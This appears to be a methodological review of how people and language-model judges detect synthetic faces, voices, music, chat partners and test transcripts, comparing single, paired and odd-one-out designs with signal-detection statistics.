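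Remembering a celebrity's face was not a substitute for having a genuine photograph on the screen. Among participants who saw one picture at a time, those who knew a celebrity's appearance well were better at accepting real photographs but, if anything, slightly worse at catching synthetic ones. Familiarity may make people more tolerant of variation because they have seen the same face in different lighting and moods. A genuine photograph on the screen lets them compare details such as the nose or jawline directly.

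The celebrity experiment suggests that a genuine item can also help by adding evidence. A trusted photograph shows what the person looks like, which the judge can't learn from the picture under test. A repeated sentence instead removes noise, so the listener makes better use of the evidence already in the synthetic clip. Removing noise does little for a judge whose d′ is close to zero, because it can only magnify the sensitivity the judge already has, but new evidence can help even that judge.

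### Comparisons that changed more than the display

The widest gap between paired and single judgments comes from a test of art. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science to judge pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. They picked the synthetic picture in 75.2% of pairs but judged only 46.4% of single pictures correctly. The usual formulas give a d′ of 0.96 for pairs and about −0.14 for single pictures.

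The same people did both tasks, which is a strength, but they saw different pictures in each. The standalone task had only three pictures, and one of them, a melancholy dog in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper, fooled 78% of the judges. Without that picture, the standalone d′ would be about 0.45. One of the five pairs set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside DALL-E 2's variation on it, and 93.5% of the judges chose correctly. Anyone who recognises *The Kiss* can solve that pair without looking for signs of AI. Gajewska's judges often explained their choices in comparative terms, calling one picture "too" perfect next to the other, which suggests that they used the comparison. The size of the comparison's effect remains unknown because there were only eight trials and the two tasks had no pictures in common.

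Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard used both designs in 2022 with deepfake videos, in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. In the two experiments, people either saw the real and fake versions of a video together or judged a single video, according to *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), a survey. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports 66% accuracy for single videos. With a neutral criterion, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, which would by itself produce 72% accuracy in pairs, so only a pairwise score above 72% would be evidence that seeing the original helps. Some of the videos showed political figures, and *Is this real?* notes that familiarity with them may have affected detection.

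Both designs have a longer history in tests of conversation. In a two-party Turing test, the judge exchanges messages with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a program. In the three-party version, which is closer to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and picks the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the program. The judge can compare the program with a real person rather than with an idea of how people talk, and the judge can't call both partners human, knowing that exactly one is.

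ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, allows a rough check because it took part in both two-party and three-party tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public two-party test online. Judges took ELIZA for human in 22% of games and real people for human in 66%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. In the three-party test of 2025, judges chose ELIZA over the real person 23% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. ELIZA was therefore no easier to detect in the direct comparison. But the judges came from different populations, and members of the public who seek out a Turing test may be more motivated than the students and paid participants in the three-party test.

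Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, report the opposite. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, in a single chat and in a dual chat, where participants talked to the model and a person in parallel. When the model was instructed to imitate a human, 44% of participants identified it in the single chat and 71% in the dual chat. Without those instructions, the figures were 68% and 93%. Both differences are statistically significant, though each group had only 29 to 41 people.

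Apart from the second chat, the dual setup differed in several ways that could each have raised the score. The dual chat lasted five minutes rather than two, and its participants had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. Testers could also double their pay by answering correctly. The person in the other chat earned the same bonus if the tester got it right, and so had a reason to act as recognisably human as possible.

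The single-chat score is also only a hit rate, because the partner was always the AI. If participants would have mistaken 34% of real people for AI, as judges did in the 2023 public test, then d′ for the model that imitated a human rose from about 0.3 in the single chat to 0.8 in the dual chat. If they would have mistaken only 17%, d′ was 0.8 in both, and adding the second chat did not improve detection.

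### When the synthetic item looks more genuine

The negative d′ values of Gray and colleagues' untrained controls are an example of AI hyperrealism, in which people judge synthetic items to be genuine more often than genuine ones. The name comes from 2023 research on faces by Miller and colleagues. Their explanation is that a face generator learns from a large collection of photographs in which moderate features are the most common, and reproduces those features even more often, so its faces come out close to average. Average faces seem familiar and are hard to remember, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign that the face is real.

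Something similar happened with conversation in the three-party test of 2025. Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes replies of a few words and skips full stops. Judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, which is a d′ of −0.87. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time. Judges most often cited writing style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts, and few tested knowledge or reasoning.

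A genuine item doesn't correct this kind of error. The judge compares the two items, finds that the synthetic one better fits their idea of a human, and chooses wrongly more often. At a d′ of −0.87, the model predicts 33% correct in single conversations and 27% in pairs. Judges' ideas about AI can also mislead them. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI, even though a real person was answering them in the next window.

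Judges can score below 50% in a sound test because they go by their beliefs about people, and a program can match those beliefs better than a real person does. Rahimov and colleagues reject results like the 73%, arguing that a machine cannot outperform humans at being human, so a test with such scores must have gone wrong. That would be true if judges knew perfectly what people are like. The face experiments show the same reversal with fixed photographs, where nobody could have misunderstood a role or failed to make an effort.

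Their criticism does have merit on a narrower point. A pairwise score depends on the genuine item as much as on the synthetic one, and Jones and Bergen paid their human partners no bonus for being convincing. The median game had eight messages, so a person who typed a few bored replies would have been easy to beat. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate shows that it seemed more human than these people did in about four minutes of chat. People with more time and a reason to try might have done better against it.

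Pairing does make clear what counts as success, which single judgments can leave unclear. In the public test of 2023, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, but real people passed in 66%, so the judges could still tell GPT-4 from a person, with a d′ of about 0.4. In the two-party test of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. A rate near 50% in tests like these doesn't establish parity, because real people may pass more often. In a three-party test, the program is compared directly with a person, so 50% does mean parity.

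### What newer generators have changed

VITS, DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 are too old to show what people can detect now, and even GPT-4.5 is several generations old. Newer synthetic voices are much harder to detect. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played single clips to 172 people. For voices cloned with an ElevenLabs tool, d′ was 0.20, compared with 1.07 for VITS in Mai and colleagues' experiment. Ivory and colleagues' listeners could play each clip only once, so the generator may not explain the whole gap. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, also found weak detection. Their participants identified AI voices as AI about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the original voice to be the same person about 80% of the time.

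Video shows a similar trend. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), people's average accuracy was 50.5%. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), neither brain activity nor eye movements clearly distinguished deepfakes from real videos. Both differed for videos of lookalikes, so the measurements could detect some kinds of substitution.

Results for faces do not follow a simple trend. Kramer and colleagues also had ChatGPT invent faces of people who do not exist, and their participants had a d′ of −0.50, almost the same as Gray and colleagues' controls had with StyleGAN3. But Ivory and colleagues' participants had a d′ of 0.85 with faces from Adobe Firefly, another recent generator, and showed no sign of hyperrealism. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of more than 50,000 people who judged pictures from Firefly, Midjourney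 and Stable Diffusion, including full-length and group scenes. They recognised 76% of the synthetic pictures and 74% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 1.35. Hyperrealism therefore depends on the generator and the kind of picture, so an evaluator has to measure it each time.

Pairing also helps less as generators improve. At the d′ of 0.20 for cloned voices, the model predicts 54% correct with single clips and 56% with pairs. If both clips in a pair use the same sentence and half of the variation cancels, the paired score rises only to 58%. An evaluator would need well over a thousand trials in each design to show that this four-point advantage over single clips was real.

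Standalone judgments also involve comparison, because judges remember the clips they have just heard. Ivory and colleagues cite an experiment by Lavan and colleagues in which genuine voices seemed less real when heard among good clones than among cruder computer speech. As synthetic items improve, judges can begin to doubt the genuine ones, which raises false alarms in any session that mixes the two.

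### Asking which is better

Developers of synthetic speech have long used side-by-side tests, but usually to ask listeners which clip sounds better. Such preferences do not measure how often synthetic clips pass as human, so Varadhan and colleagues introduced the human fooling rate, the share that do so in standalone judgments.

StyleTTS2's developers had reported that listeners rated its synthetic speech slightly above genuine recordings of the same speaker in direct comparisons of quality. Varadhan and colleagues tested the system on LJSpeech, the collection of recordings from which Mai and colleagues took their English clips, and asked listeners whether the speech was human or synthetic. Listeners judged StyleTTS2 to be human 61% of the time and the real speaker 78% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ was about 0.5).

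Varadhan and colleagues suspect that people who rate a clip against a reference recording reward similarity to the reference. If the reference is a flat reading of a book, a synthetic voice can match it without sounding lifelike. Listeners who judged lively conversational speech could name the faults that showed a voice was synthetic. They reported a digital-sounding voice in 36% of clips from openly available systems and 7% of clips from real speakers, and unnatural pauses in 23% of the synthetic clips and 4% of the real ones.

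A voice can also be rated higher for quality than real speakers without seeming more human than they do. PlayHT scored 85 out of 100 for quality, ten points more than the real speakers, but passed as human about as often as they did. The difference may reflect a cleaner or more pleasant sound, which listeners enjoy but do not treat as evidence that a person is speaking.

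## What have studies with more than two items found?

Few studies have people judge three or more items at once, and most of those do not hide one synthetic item among genuine ones. Some place a genuine item among synthetic ones, and others mix people and chatbots in a group conversation. Their raw scores are hard to compare because the studies differ in their chance rates and in what they count as correct.

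### One philosopher and four imitations

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser tested whether a language model could pass for a particular writer. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers from the model to each question, without picking out the best. Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to find the one a human had written, so the chance rate was 20%.

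The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time; the researchers had predicted 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to find the answer given by "an actual human philosopher" rather than Dennett's in particular, were right 24% of the time.

With five answers to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the experts' 51% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. Under the equal-variance model, the same experts would get 77% right in pairs. The blog readers' d′ was about 0.96 and the ordinary participants' about 0.16. The experts' wrong choices were spread over four machine answers, so they chose each one about 12% of the time on average, and it would be misleading to say that a typical machine answer fooled them half of the time. For two of the ten questions, however, experts chose one of the machine answers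 more often than Dennett's own.

The gap between the groups partly reflects knowledge of Dennett's views, not just skill at spotting AI. Someone who knows his views can reject a fluent answer because Dennett would have disagreed with it, while an ordinary participant can judge only by the style and the quality of the argument.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still instructive because it reverses the embedded design, placing one genuine item among synthetic ones.

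### Why the mirror image is a different test

Under the equal-variance model, the two designs are equally hard, because picking the most genuine-looking of five items follows the same formula as picking the most artificial-looking one. With real materials, their difficulty can differ a great deal, because the judge learns what is normal from the fillers.

If customers' kettle reviews vary widely while a model's are much alike, a synthetic review has to be quite strange to stand out from four genuine ones. But a customer's review is easy to find among four synthetic ones, even if it would seem ordinary among other customers' reviews.

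For example, suppose the average synthetic item seems more artificial than the average genuine item by one standard deviation of the genuine items, but the synthetic items vary only half as much. In arrays of five, the same judge working with the same materials would find one synthetic item among four genuine ones 50% of the time, and one genuine item among four synthetic ones 68% of the time. In pairs, where the two designs are identical, the judge would be right 81% of the time. If the genuine items were the more uniform ones by the same margin, the 50% and 68% would be swapped.

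The errors also have different causes. When the fillers are synthetic, the generator has four chances to produce something more convincing than the genuine item, so errors depend on its best attempt. Judges shown genuine fillers go wrong when one of them happens to look artificial, so errors depend on the oddest genuine item. The experts' 51% therefore does not show how often they would have found one machine answer among four by Dennett.

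The reversed test, with one synthetic answer among genuine ones, would have been awkward to run. Dennett would have had to answer each question four more times, presumably repeating himself, or other philosophers would have had to supply the extra answers, bringing their own opinions and styles. Generating four more synthetic answers takes little effort, which may be one reason researchers end up hiding one genuine item among synthetic ones.

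### Three songs and a 97% failure rate

In November 2025, the music streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people cannot tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had played two synthetic tracks and one genuine one to 9,000 adults in eight countries. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock tracks, and the genuine one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

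The 97% failure rate depends heavily on the scoring rule, which O'Brien describes in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Listeners had to say which tracks, if any, were fully AI-generated, and Deezer and Ipsos counted anyone who mislabelled even one track as having failed.

A listener who flips a coin for each track gets all three right 12.5% of the time and so fails 87.5% of the time. A listener who knows that exactly two tracks are synthetic has only three possible answers to choose from, so a guess fails 67% of the time. Even a listener who labels each track correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, makes at least one mistake, and so fails, 49% of the time.

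Only 3% of the listeners passed, far below the 12.5% expected from coin flips. This could mean that the synthetic tracks sounded more human than the genuine one, but a reluctance to call music synthetic would explain it equally well. A listener who hears no difference and calls 19% of all tracks synthetic has a 2.9% chance of getting all three right (0.19 × 0.19 × 0.81), and would label about 40% of individual tracks correctly.

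The 97% failure rate is consistent with an accuracy per track of anywhere from 3% to 68%. Accuracy would have been 3% if everyone who failed had mislabelled all three tracks, and 68% if they had each mislabelled only one.

O'Brien obtained the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same question. One person labelled all three correctly, so the failure rate was 90%, but the ten labelled 43% of the individual tracks correctly. With only 30 labels, that is compatible with guessing. Several said that one song was so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap and called it real.

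A pairwise test of music found a much lower failure rate than Deezer's. Scientific American describes a study in which listeners heard pairs of songs and had to say which one came from Suno, an AI music generator. They were right 53% of the time and wrong 47% of the time. The two studies can't be compared cleanly because they used different songs, but listeners close to guessing would fail about half of the time in pairs and about seven times out of eight under Deezer's rule.

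A strict rule does no harm if the researchers report how often guessing would meet it. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), a large study of single pictures, looks at how many people judged at least nine of their first ten pictures correctly, and notes that about 1% of people would do so by guessing.

Deezer's survey also included only one genuine track, a weakness that no scoring rule can fix. With nine thousand respondents, it gives a precise estimate of how the public hears these three tracks. But if listeners mistook the genuine one for AI, the reason might be something about that recording rather than how people hear human music in general.

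### People and chatbots in the same room

In *The Turing Game*, Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues (2025) put two people and one chatbot in a group chat with no time limit. The three speakers were the items, and the two people were also the judges. Each person knew that one of the other two speakers was a chatbot and had to accuse one of them. The people won only if both accused the chatbot.

Each judge chose between only two candidates, as in a three-party Turing test, although three speakers were present. One person guessing is right half of the time. Both people must be right to win, so two people guessing independently win a quarter of their games. People won 76% of the games that ended in a clear win or loss. Their average individual accuracy in those games was therefore between 76%, if both players were always right or wrong together, and 88%, if they were never both wrong.

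That 76% leaves out the quarter of games in which someone surrendered. Players may have been more likely to give up when they were unsure, so the finished games may have been easier. If surrenders count as failures, the success rate falls to 54%, still more than twice the chance rate.

The two people could also help each other, because each wanted the other to recognise them and so had a reason to behave in an obviously human way. Accuracy reached about 80% after two or three minutes of conversation and then levelled off. Players' skill also mattered. One chatbot won about 25% of its games, but only 12% when the researchers gave more weight to games between strong players.

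In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) did not tell judges how many chatbots to expect. They randomly assigned 17 people and 19 chatbots to rooms of four. After three minutes of conversation, every participant had to name the humans in their room. Each judged three others, so there were eight possible answers, and random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

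The human judges had a precision of 0.500, so half of the participants they named as human were human. Their recall was 0.658, so they found about two-thirds of the humans. These definitions follow the main text, but a figure caption treats AI as the category to be found. The judges' overall accuracy was 72.1%, which Di Maio and colleagues compare with the chance rate of 12.5%.

That comparison is correct only if 72.1% is the share of judges' answers that were entirely right. Precision and recall count individual labels, and accuracy may too. Suppose it does, and let h be the share of humans among the participants being judged. The judges missed 0.342h and correctly identified 0.658h. Because precision was 0.500, they also mistook an equal number of chatbots for humans. The errors add up to h, so accuracy is 1 − h, and h must be 28%.

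On this reading, a judge who called everyone AI would also have been right 72% of the time. The judges could still tell chatbots from humans, calling about 75% of the chatbots AI but only 34% of the humans (d′ of about 1.1). This ability is hard to see from accuracy alone when most participants are synthetic.

The chatbots were fairly easy opponents because they ran on small, openly available models, wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, and sent about 3.5 times as many. People averaged 5.3 words per message, which left little text to judge. An evaluator who builds an array of finished items can match their lengths, but in a live conversation a talkative chatbot changes how much the genuine speakers say. The judge's impressions of the speakers are then not independent, although the usual formulas assume they are.

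*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which small teams of schoolchildren chatted anonymously with an equal number of chatbots, each impersonating one of the children. After every 100-second round, the children voted on whom to eliminate. Chatbots received 79.3% of the children's votes on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though they had more personal information to use by then. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

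In the first round of a game with three children and three chatbots, each child could vote for any of the five others, three of whom were chatbots, so a random vote would be right 60% of the time. Each child could also easily pick out the chatbot that was claiming to be them. On the second day, the children relied more on questions about things the chatbots could not know, such as the colour of the wall.

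### One synthetic item among several genuine ones

None of these studies asked a judge to find exactly one synthetic item among two or more genuine ones. Such tests appear to be rare with human judges. Studies of images usually show pictures one at a time or in pairs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), for example, presents a series of 20 pictures and asks for a judgment on each. Arrays of AI test transcripts have this form, but their judges are language models.

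Some group studies come close to testing whether people can find one machine among humans. A spectator of the Turing Game would have to find one chatbot among three speakers, but Lewandowski and colleagues scored only the players. Some rooms in the Turing Hotel may have held three people and one chatbot, but the published scores combine all the rooms. *Time to Talk* (2025) put a language-model agent among human players of Mafia, a party game in which a secret group tries to avoid exposure. The agent won about as often as the people did, but it could win even if everyone knew it was a machine, so the win rate does not measure detection.

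### Does the number of items matter?

The studies differ in so many ways that the number of items cannot explain the differences in their scores:

| Study | What the judge assessed | What counted as success | Success by guessing | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* | Five answers, four synthetic | Finding the human answer | 20% | 51% (experts), 24% (ordinary participants) |
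| Deezer | Three tracks, two synthetic | Labelling all three correctly | 12.5% | 3% |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Two other speakers, one synthetic | Both players accusing the chatbot | 25% | 76% of decided games |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Three other speakers, unknown mix | Naming all the humans and nobody else, or labelling one speaker correctly | 12.5% or 50% | 72% |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Five other speakers at first, three synthetic | Voting for any chatbot | 60% at first | 79%, then 87% |

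These studies show that people can beat chance when comparing several speakers or texts, at least against weak imitations. They leave open whether adding a third, fourth or fifth item makes a judge more or less sensitive.

Only the schoolchildren's game provides data on group size, because its groups shrank as players left. In Schumacher and colleagues' statistical model, each additional player still in the game multiplied the odds of a correct vote by about 1.85 at the start of the first day. Guessing would produce much the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that larger groups help. With six players, three of the five candidates a child can vote for are chatbots, so a random vote is right 60% of the time. If the children eliminate one chatbot, that falls to 50%, and if they eliminate another, it falls to 33%. The odds of a correct guess are therefore 1.5 times as high with six players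 as with five, and twice as high with five as with four. The children probably also eliminated the most obvious chatbots first, which left the more convincing ones for the smaller groups.

To measure the effect of array size, an evaluator would have to show the same synthetic items with one, two and four genuine items, randomly assign judges to array sizes, and compare d′ rather than percent correct. If d′ fell from 1 with pairs to 0.8 with arrays of five, the evaluator would need about 1,200 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

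## Can a judge find the odd item without recognising it as synthetic?

A judge who sees several genuine items together can work out what they have in common and choose the item that lacks it. This odd-one-out strategy can succeed even when the difference has nothing to do with AI, for example when one long review appears among four short ones. It fails with a pair, because neither item is the odd one out. Kissane and colleagues suspected that their judge was using this strategy, and gave up the embedded design partly for that reason.

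### Looking for one test among real transcripts

In Kissane and colleagues' needle-in-a-haystack test, a language model judge looks for one test transcript among several from deployment. They repeated the test with many samples of deployment transcripts, and took a test transcript to be more realistic the less often the judge found it. They liked the design because an evaluator can adjust its difficulty by changing the number of deployment transcripts.

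The researchers dropped this design partly because several long programming sessions together often exceeded the amount of text the model could read at once, or used up the researchers' allowance for sending text to it.

The other reason was that the judge seemed to "cheat" by picking out the transcript that lacked features the others shared. The deployment transcripts came from narrow sources, so they had features in common that real use in general does not have. The researchers noticed this in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The genuine transcripts in those tests came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and most were short. In its written reasoning, the judge would mention that the test transcript was much longer than the others. Kissane and colleagues doubted that the judge treated length as a general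 sign of a test, since many tests consist of a single message and many real conversations are long.

They report no accuracy figures for the embedded design and do not compare arrays with matched and unmatched lengths. The judge may also have mentioned length but chosen for another reason, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Their observation is a good reason to suspect that the judge used the odd-one-out strategy, but it does not show how much the strategy raised the judge's score.

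### Two questions, two scores

Food scientists have studied a similar problem for decades. Suppose a taster gets three cups of lemonade, two from the same recipe and one with more sugar. If the question is "Which is sweetest?", the task is a three-item forced choice. If the question is "Which is different?", it is a triangle test. Guessing is right a third of the time in both tasks, but a taster with the same sensitivity in both gets a different score on each.

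*Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) gives the formulas. A taster looking for the sweetest of three cups picks the one that gives the strongest impression of sweetness, so the usual formula for an array applies with m = 3.

A taster looking for the odd cup has to compare distances. The two cups that taste most alike must be the matching ones, and the cup left over is the answer:

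accuracy = 2 ∫ [Φ(d′√(2/3) − x√3) + Φ(−d′√(2/3) − x√3)] φ(x) dx, over all positive values of x

Picking the review that differs most from the others is a weaker strategy than picking the most artificial one, because it ignores the direction of the difference. Suppose a judge's impressions of artificiality are −1.0 and 0.9 for two genuine kettle reviews and 1.2 for a synthetic one. A judge looking for the most artificial review picks the synthetic one, but a judge looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the genuine review at −1.0, because 0.9 and 1.2 are close together.

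The two formulas give these results:

| d′ | "Which is synthetic?" | "Which is different?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 36% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 87% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |

At a d′ of 1, the same judge is right 63% of the time when asked which of three samples is sweetest, but 42% of the time when asked which is the odd one out, as in a triangle test. This is called Gridgeman's paradox, after N. T. Gridgeman, who wrote about triangle tests in 1970, because people could tell two recipes apart in one test and apparently not in the other, which seemed contradictory. The gap arises because the two tests involve different decision rules, and it remains even when tasters in the triangle test know that only the sweetness varies.

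*Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) tested this explanation with smells. Eighteen people sniffed sets of three paper strips, two dipped in one concentration of a scented chemical and one in another. Depending on the session, they picked the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. Averaged over six concentrations, they were right 47% of the time when looking for the odd strip and 65% when looking for the strongest or weakest.

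Converting the results to d′ with the appropriate formulas largely removed the difference. A tenfold difference in concentration corresponded to a d′ of about 3.9 for the "odd" question and 3.6 for the other two, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Everyone answered the "odd" question first, so practice could have raised d′ on the later questions, but it was slightly lower on those, if anything.

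Frijters also included sets of three identical strips, which revealed a position bias that depended on what people were asked to find. People looking for the odd or the strongest strip chose the first one about 43% of the time, while those looking for the weakest chose the last one 44% of the time. Frijters suggests that the nose adapts to a smell, which would make later strips seem weaker.

The triangle test is particularly poor at detecting small differences because its accuracy hardly rises as d′ increases from zero. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that judges with a d′ of 0.5 do better than guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That takes about 65 trials if the judges look for the synthetic item and about 2,700 if they look only for the odd one. If judges pick the odd one out based only on how artificial each item seems, a score close to chance is therefore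 very weak evidence that a synthetic item is convincing.

An evaluator who knows that judges are looking for the odd item can use a different conversion. Craven (1992), in *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, used simulation to calculate one for arrays of 3 to 32 items. But judges may not all use the same rule. Versfeld, Dai and Green show in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task* that the best rule for finding the odd item depends on how strongly the impressions of the items are correlated. People may not follow any of the standard rules. In *Some memories are odder than others*, participants had to find the odd item in sets of three, such as a new item shown with two they had studied, and their choices violated the known signal detection rules for the task.

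### When the odd item differs in another way

The table assumes that the items differ only in how artificial they seem. Reviews and transcripts also differ in length, topic, layout and tone, and a synthetic item may stand out far more in any of these than in how artificial it seems.

Suppose a judge cannot detect artificiality, but the synthetic review is on average three standard deviations longer than the two genuine ones. The judge would be right 78% of the time by picking the review whose length differs most from the other two. An evaluator who assumed that the judge had picked the most artificial review would estimate the judge's sensitivity to artificiality (d′) at about 1.6 instead of zero.

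In a pair, the same judge sees one long review and one short one. Without a prior belief about whether synthetic reviews are longer or shorter, the judge is right 50% of the time. With a third review, the judge does far better than guessing, but only because that review shows which length is normal, so the judge can succeed without learning anything about AI.

The odd-one-out strategy can therefore lower a score if artificiality is the only difference between the items, or raise it if the genuine items share a conspicuous feature that the synthetic item lacks. This also undermines the adjustable difficulty that attracted Kissane and colleagues, because adding deployment transcripts lowers the chance rate but also gives the judge more examples of what those transcripts have in common.

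### Tests in which the odd item is the point

Some researchers want judges to use the odd-one-out strategy. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced word intrusion to evaluate topic models, programs that group words often found in the same documents. Judges see words from one group plus an intruder, such as "goal, striker, referee, penalty, butter", and must pick out the intruder. If they can, the group has a theme that people recognise. The judge does not need to know the theme in advance, and the test works with any theme.

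Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the odd-one-out task to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many separate signals called latents. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as dates or legal language. The judge saw five short snippets, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and had to find the exception. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, against 20% by chance. With the snippets that activated a latent most strongly, they were right 78% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, usually scored lower but found mostly the same latents easy (a rank correlation of 0.85).

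The score in these tests is evidence about the group, but someone evaluating a synthetic item wants evidence about that item. In one of Paulo and Belrose's experiments, all five snippets activated the same latent, but four did so at one strength and the intruder at another. When the four were among the strongest examples and the intruder among the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When four weak examples surrounded a strong one, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Strong examples probably share an obvious pattern that a weak one lacks, while weak examples have little in common that a judge could notice.

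People's scores depend on the group of items too. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that extract concepts from texts. Participants saw four cases and had to find the one that did not fit the concept, so they would be right 25% of the time by guessing. For passages from scientific papers, they were right 35% of the time with one program's concepts and 70% with another's. A synthetic review is likewise easier to find when the genuine ones are similar to each other.

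### What a simple rule can achieve

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured how far a judge's success depends on superficial cues. They ran intruder detection on 141 latents from Boltz-1, an openly available AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In each trial, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw five stretches of protein with certain amino acids highlighted. In four, the highlights marked where the latent was active. The fifth was the intruder, with highlights at positions copied from a genuine example. The judge found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, against a chance rate of 20%.

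The researchers then wrote simple rules for choosing an answer. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judge. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to match that of the other stretches. The judge was right in 15.3% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% of other trials with the same latents. It had apparently been matching amino acids and showed no sign of understanding their biological context. The instructions probably encouraged this by telling it to start with the identity of the amino acids.

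Picking the stretch whose number of highlighted amino acids was furthest from the median gave the right answer 24.2% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder's number was the clear outlier and 32% of the time otherwise. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that this cue added about three percentage points to the judge's overall score. To establish that their judge was using length, Kissane and colleagues would have needed the same kind of comparison, with transcript length in place of highlight counts.

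Trying to remove one cue can create another. If Jedryszek and Crook had matched only the number of highlights and placed them at random, a rule could have found the intruder 80.4% of the time, because the genuine stretches all had a highlighted amino acid at the centre and the intruder usually would not. They instead copied the positions from real examples, and a rule based only on the positions was then right 20.4% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did place the intruder's highlights at random, but whether this left a similar cue depends on where the highlighted words fell in their snippets. An evaluator who cuts long test transcripts to the length of real ones could make a similar mistake if the test transcripts then stop mid-sentence and the real ones do not.

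The item chosen as the intruder may also not be one. In 5.8% of the protein trials, the latent was active somewhere in the intruding stretch, but leaving those trials out changed the judge's accuracy only from 34.3% to 34.0%. In an authenticity test, the equivalent mistake is a "genuine" review that a customer wrote with ChatGPT, and a judge who correctly recognises it as synthetic is marked wrong. This mistake is more likely in larger arrays. If 5% of the supposedly genuine reviews are synthetic, 5% of pairs contain such a review, but 19% of arrays with four supposedly genuine reviews contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁴).

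### Checking what the judge has found

An evaluator can first run a program on the arrays that ignores what the items mean. The program measures length, number of messages, date or amount of formatting, and picks the item furthest from the median. If it does better than chance, the arrays contain a cue that a judge could use without recognising anything synthetic. The evaluator can then compare the judge's accuracy when the cue points to the synthetic item with its accuracy when the cue does not.

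A rule that beats guessing, such as picking the longest review, may rely on a real sign of AI writing or on a flaw in the test. If AI-written reviews are generally longer than customers' reviews, length is evidence of AI, and a good judge should use it. If they are longer only than the particular reviews in the array, the difference comes from the evaluator's choice of fillers. Comparing the synthetic reviews with a much broader sample of genuine ones can show which is true.

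Another check is to show two groups of judges the same arrays but ask them different questions. The first group looks for the synthetic item, while the second is told only that one item differs from the rest. If artificiality is the only difference, the second group should do clearly worse. With arrays of three, for example, a score of 63% in the first group predicts 42% in the second. If the second group also gets 63% right, the items must differ in ways that the model leaves out, and the first group's score is poor evidence of recognition. A low score in the second group does not prove that the first group recognised AI, because judges told to look for AI may simply pay more attention to features such as length.

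The most direct check is to replace the synthetic item with a genuine one from a different source and give the judge the usual instructions. For the kettle review, the replacement could be a customer's review from another shop, placed among four from Amazon. Guessing would pick it 20% of the time. Suppose judges pick the synthetic review in 50% of ordinary arrays and the review from the other shop in 45% of these control arrays. Most of their success could then come from noticing a different source. If they picked the other shop's review only 20% of the time, a difference of source would be a much less likely explanation.

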